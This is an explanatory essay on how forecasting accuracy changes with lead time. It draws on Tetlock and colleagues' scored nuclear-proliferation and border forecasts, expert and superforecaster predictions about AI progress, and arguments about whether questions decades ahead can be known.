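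In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute behind the prizes recognises a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A sound proof published in 2026 could not count by the end of 2027. He therefore put the chance of a recognised solution at only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

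Mayland's figure for 2030 was twice the panel's median. He had given weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and he suspected that some panellists had never seen it. Others may have given a low figure because of the waiting period. Readers cannot tell from the median alone whether panellists' doubts were about the mathematics or the waiting period.

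### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Long-range forecasts of politics are rarer, because someone has to record them and then wait years to score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

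The researchers compared them with a base-rate forecast, which gives every country the same probability of change, equal to the share of countries that changed. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share, so this baseline has an unfair advantage.

| Question | Share that changed | Base-rate Brier score | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2 percent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
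| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10 percent | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12 percent | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10 percent | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13 percent | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23 percent | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation clearly beat the baseline at 10 and 25 years, and they also beat educated non-experts. For the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, the experts' average forecast was 72 percent, against 9 percent for the other countries. The non-experts' averages were 52 and 13 percent. On borders, both groups beat the baseline, but experts did no better than non-experts.

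The evidence for expertise on nuclear weapons comes only from India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The statistical tests also count overlapping 5, 10 and 25-year forecasts for the same country as separate cases. Still, one expert reasoned in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, which suggests more than luck.

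Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions may capture most of what such experts know: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies could reassure it, and whether pressure could stop it. A programme takes years of engineering, much of it visible. Border changes involve no comparable preparation, which may be why knowing more about them did not help in forecasting them.

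Sceptics reply that Tetlock and colleagues chose easy questions, since anyone who read a good newspaper could dismiss Sweden or Brazil. The experts kept their lead when the researchers scored only the hard cases, but the researchers admit picking slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

### How accuracy falls with lead time

Scores worsen with lead time in every part of this study, and they worsen 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. Some of that decline comes from harder questions rather than a loss of skill. Few borders change in 5 years and many more change in 25, so the baseline gets worse too. Forecasts of borders were about a third better than the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth better at 25. Nuclear experts still had half the baseline's error at 25 years. Forecasts of the weather on a particular day lose nearly all their skill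 after about two weeks, so some political facts can be predicted several hundred times further ahead.

Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. The best method at 5 and 10 years was designed to combine different people's separate information, but a simple average did slightly better at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge still distinguishes forecasters over ten years, but that the differences between them over 25 years are mostly noise.

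Forecasting platforms have many questions, but few that were asked years ago. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with lead times from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could score only 69 of them by June 2023, and the questions with the longest lead times had not come due. The near-tie between AI systems and professional forecasters was on questions that resolve within months, so it is not evidence of how well AI systems forecast decades ahead.

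### Are some distant questions knowable?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a question like whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might be "the opposite of a sports game", with almost no randomness. Someone who fully understood AI and economics would know whether models will keep improving with scale, whether human-level AI is within reach, and whether cheap AI labour replaces human work or makes it more valuable.

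Farmer and Lafond's model offers some support for the idea that looking further ahead need not make a question harder to answer. Under their solar estimates, the chance that panels will not be cheaper than at the start is about 14 percent after 5 years, 5 percent after 17 and 1.5 percent after 50, because the steady fall in price outpaces the accumulated shocks. The price itself becomes harder to predict over the same period, and a forecaster could be nearly sure that something will happen but have little idea when.

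This works only if the trend persists, and the jobs question also depends on future politics. Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their expert panel's AI forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the experts all have the same information, they cannot all be right, so their disagreement is estimation error that better understanding could remove. Even then, the uncertainty within each expert's forecast might remain.

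The outcome in 2050 will be only weak evidence about any forecast, because it is a single result. In 1997 proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and non-experts put it at 13 percent. The experts scored better because there was no such use, but nobody knows how close the world came to it.

A better test would compare people who have a detailed theory of the subject with both a trend line and well-read outsiders on many long-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists choose the questions together and commit in advance to how far each result would change their minds. They suggest that sceptics might predict no advantage for experts beyond five years, and optimists a modest one of 0.2 standard deviations. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4 standard deviations, and the border experts' was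 indistinguishable from zero.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament, including several on AI, resolves in 2030. So far, participants' short-range accuracy has had almost no correlation with their views on the largest long-term risks. If that is still true in 2030, a good record over two or three years will be of little help in choosing whose forecasts to believe about the next fifty years.
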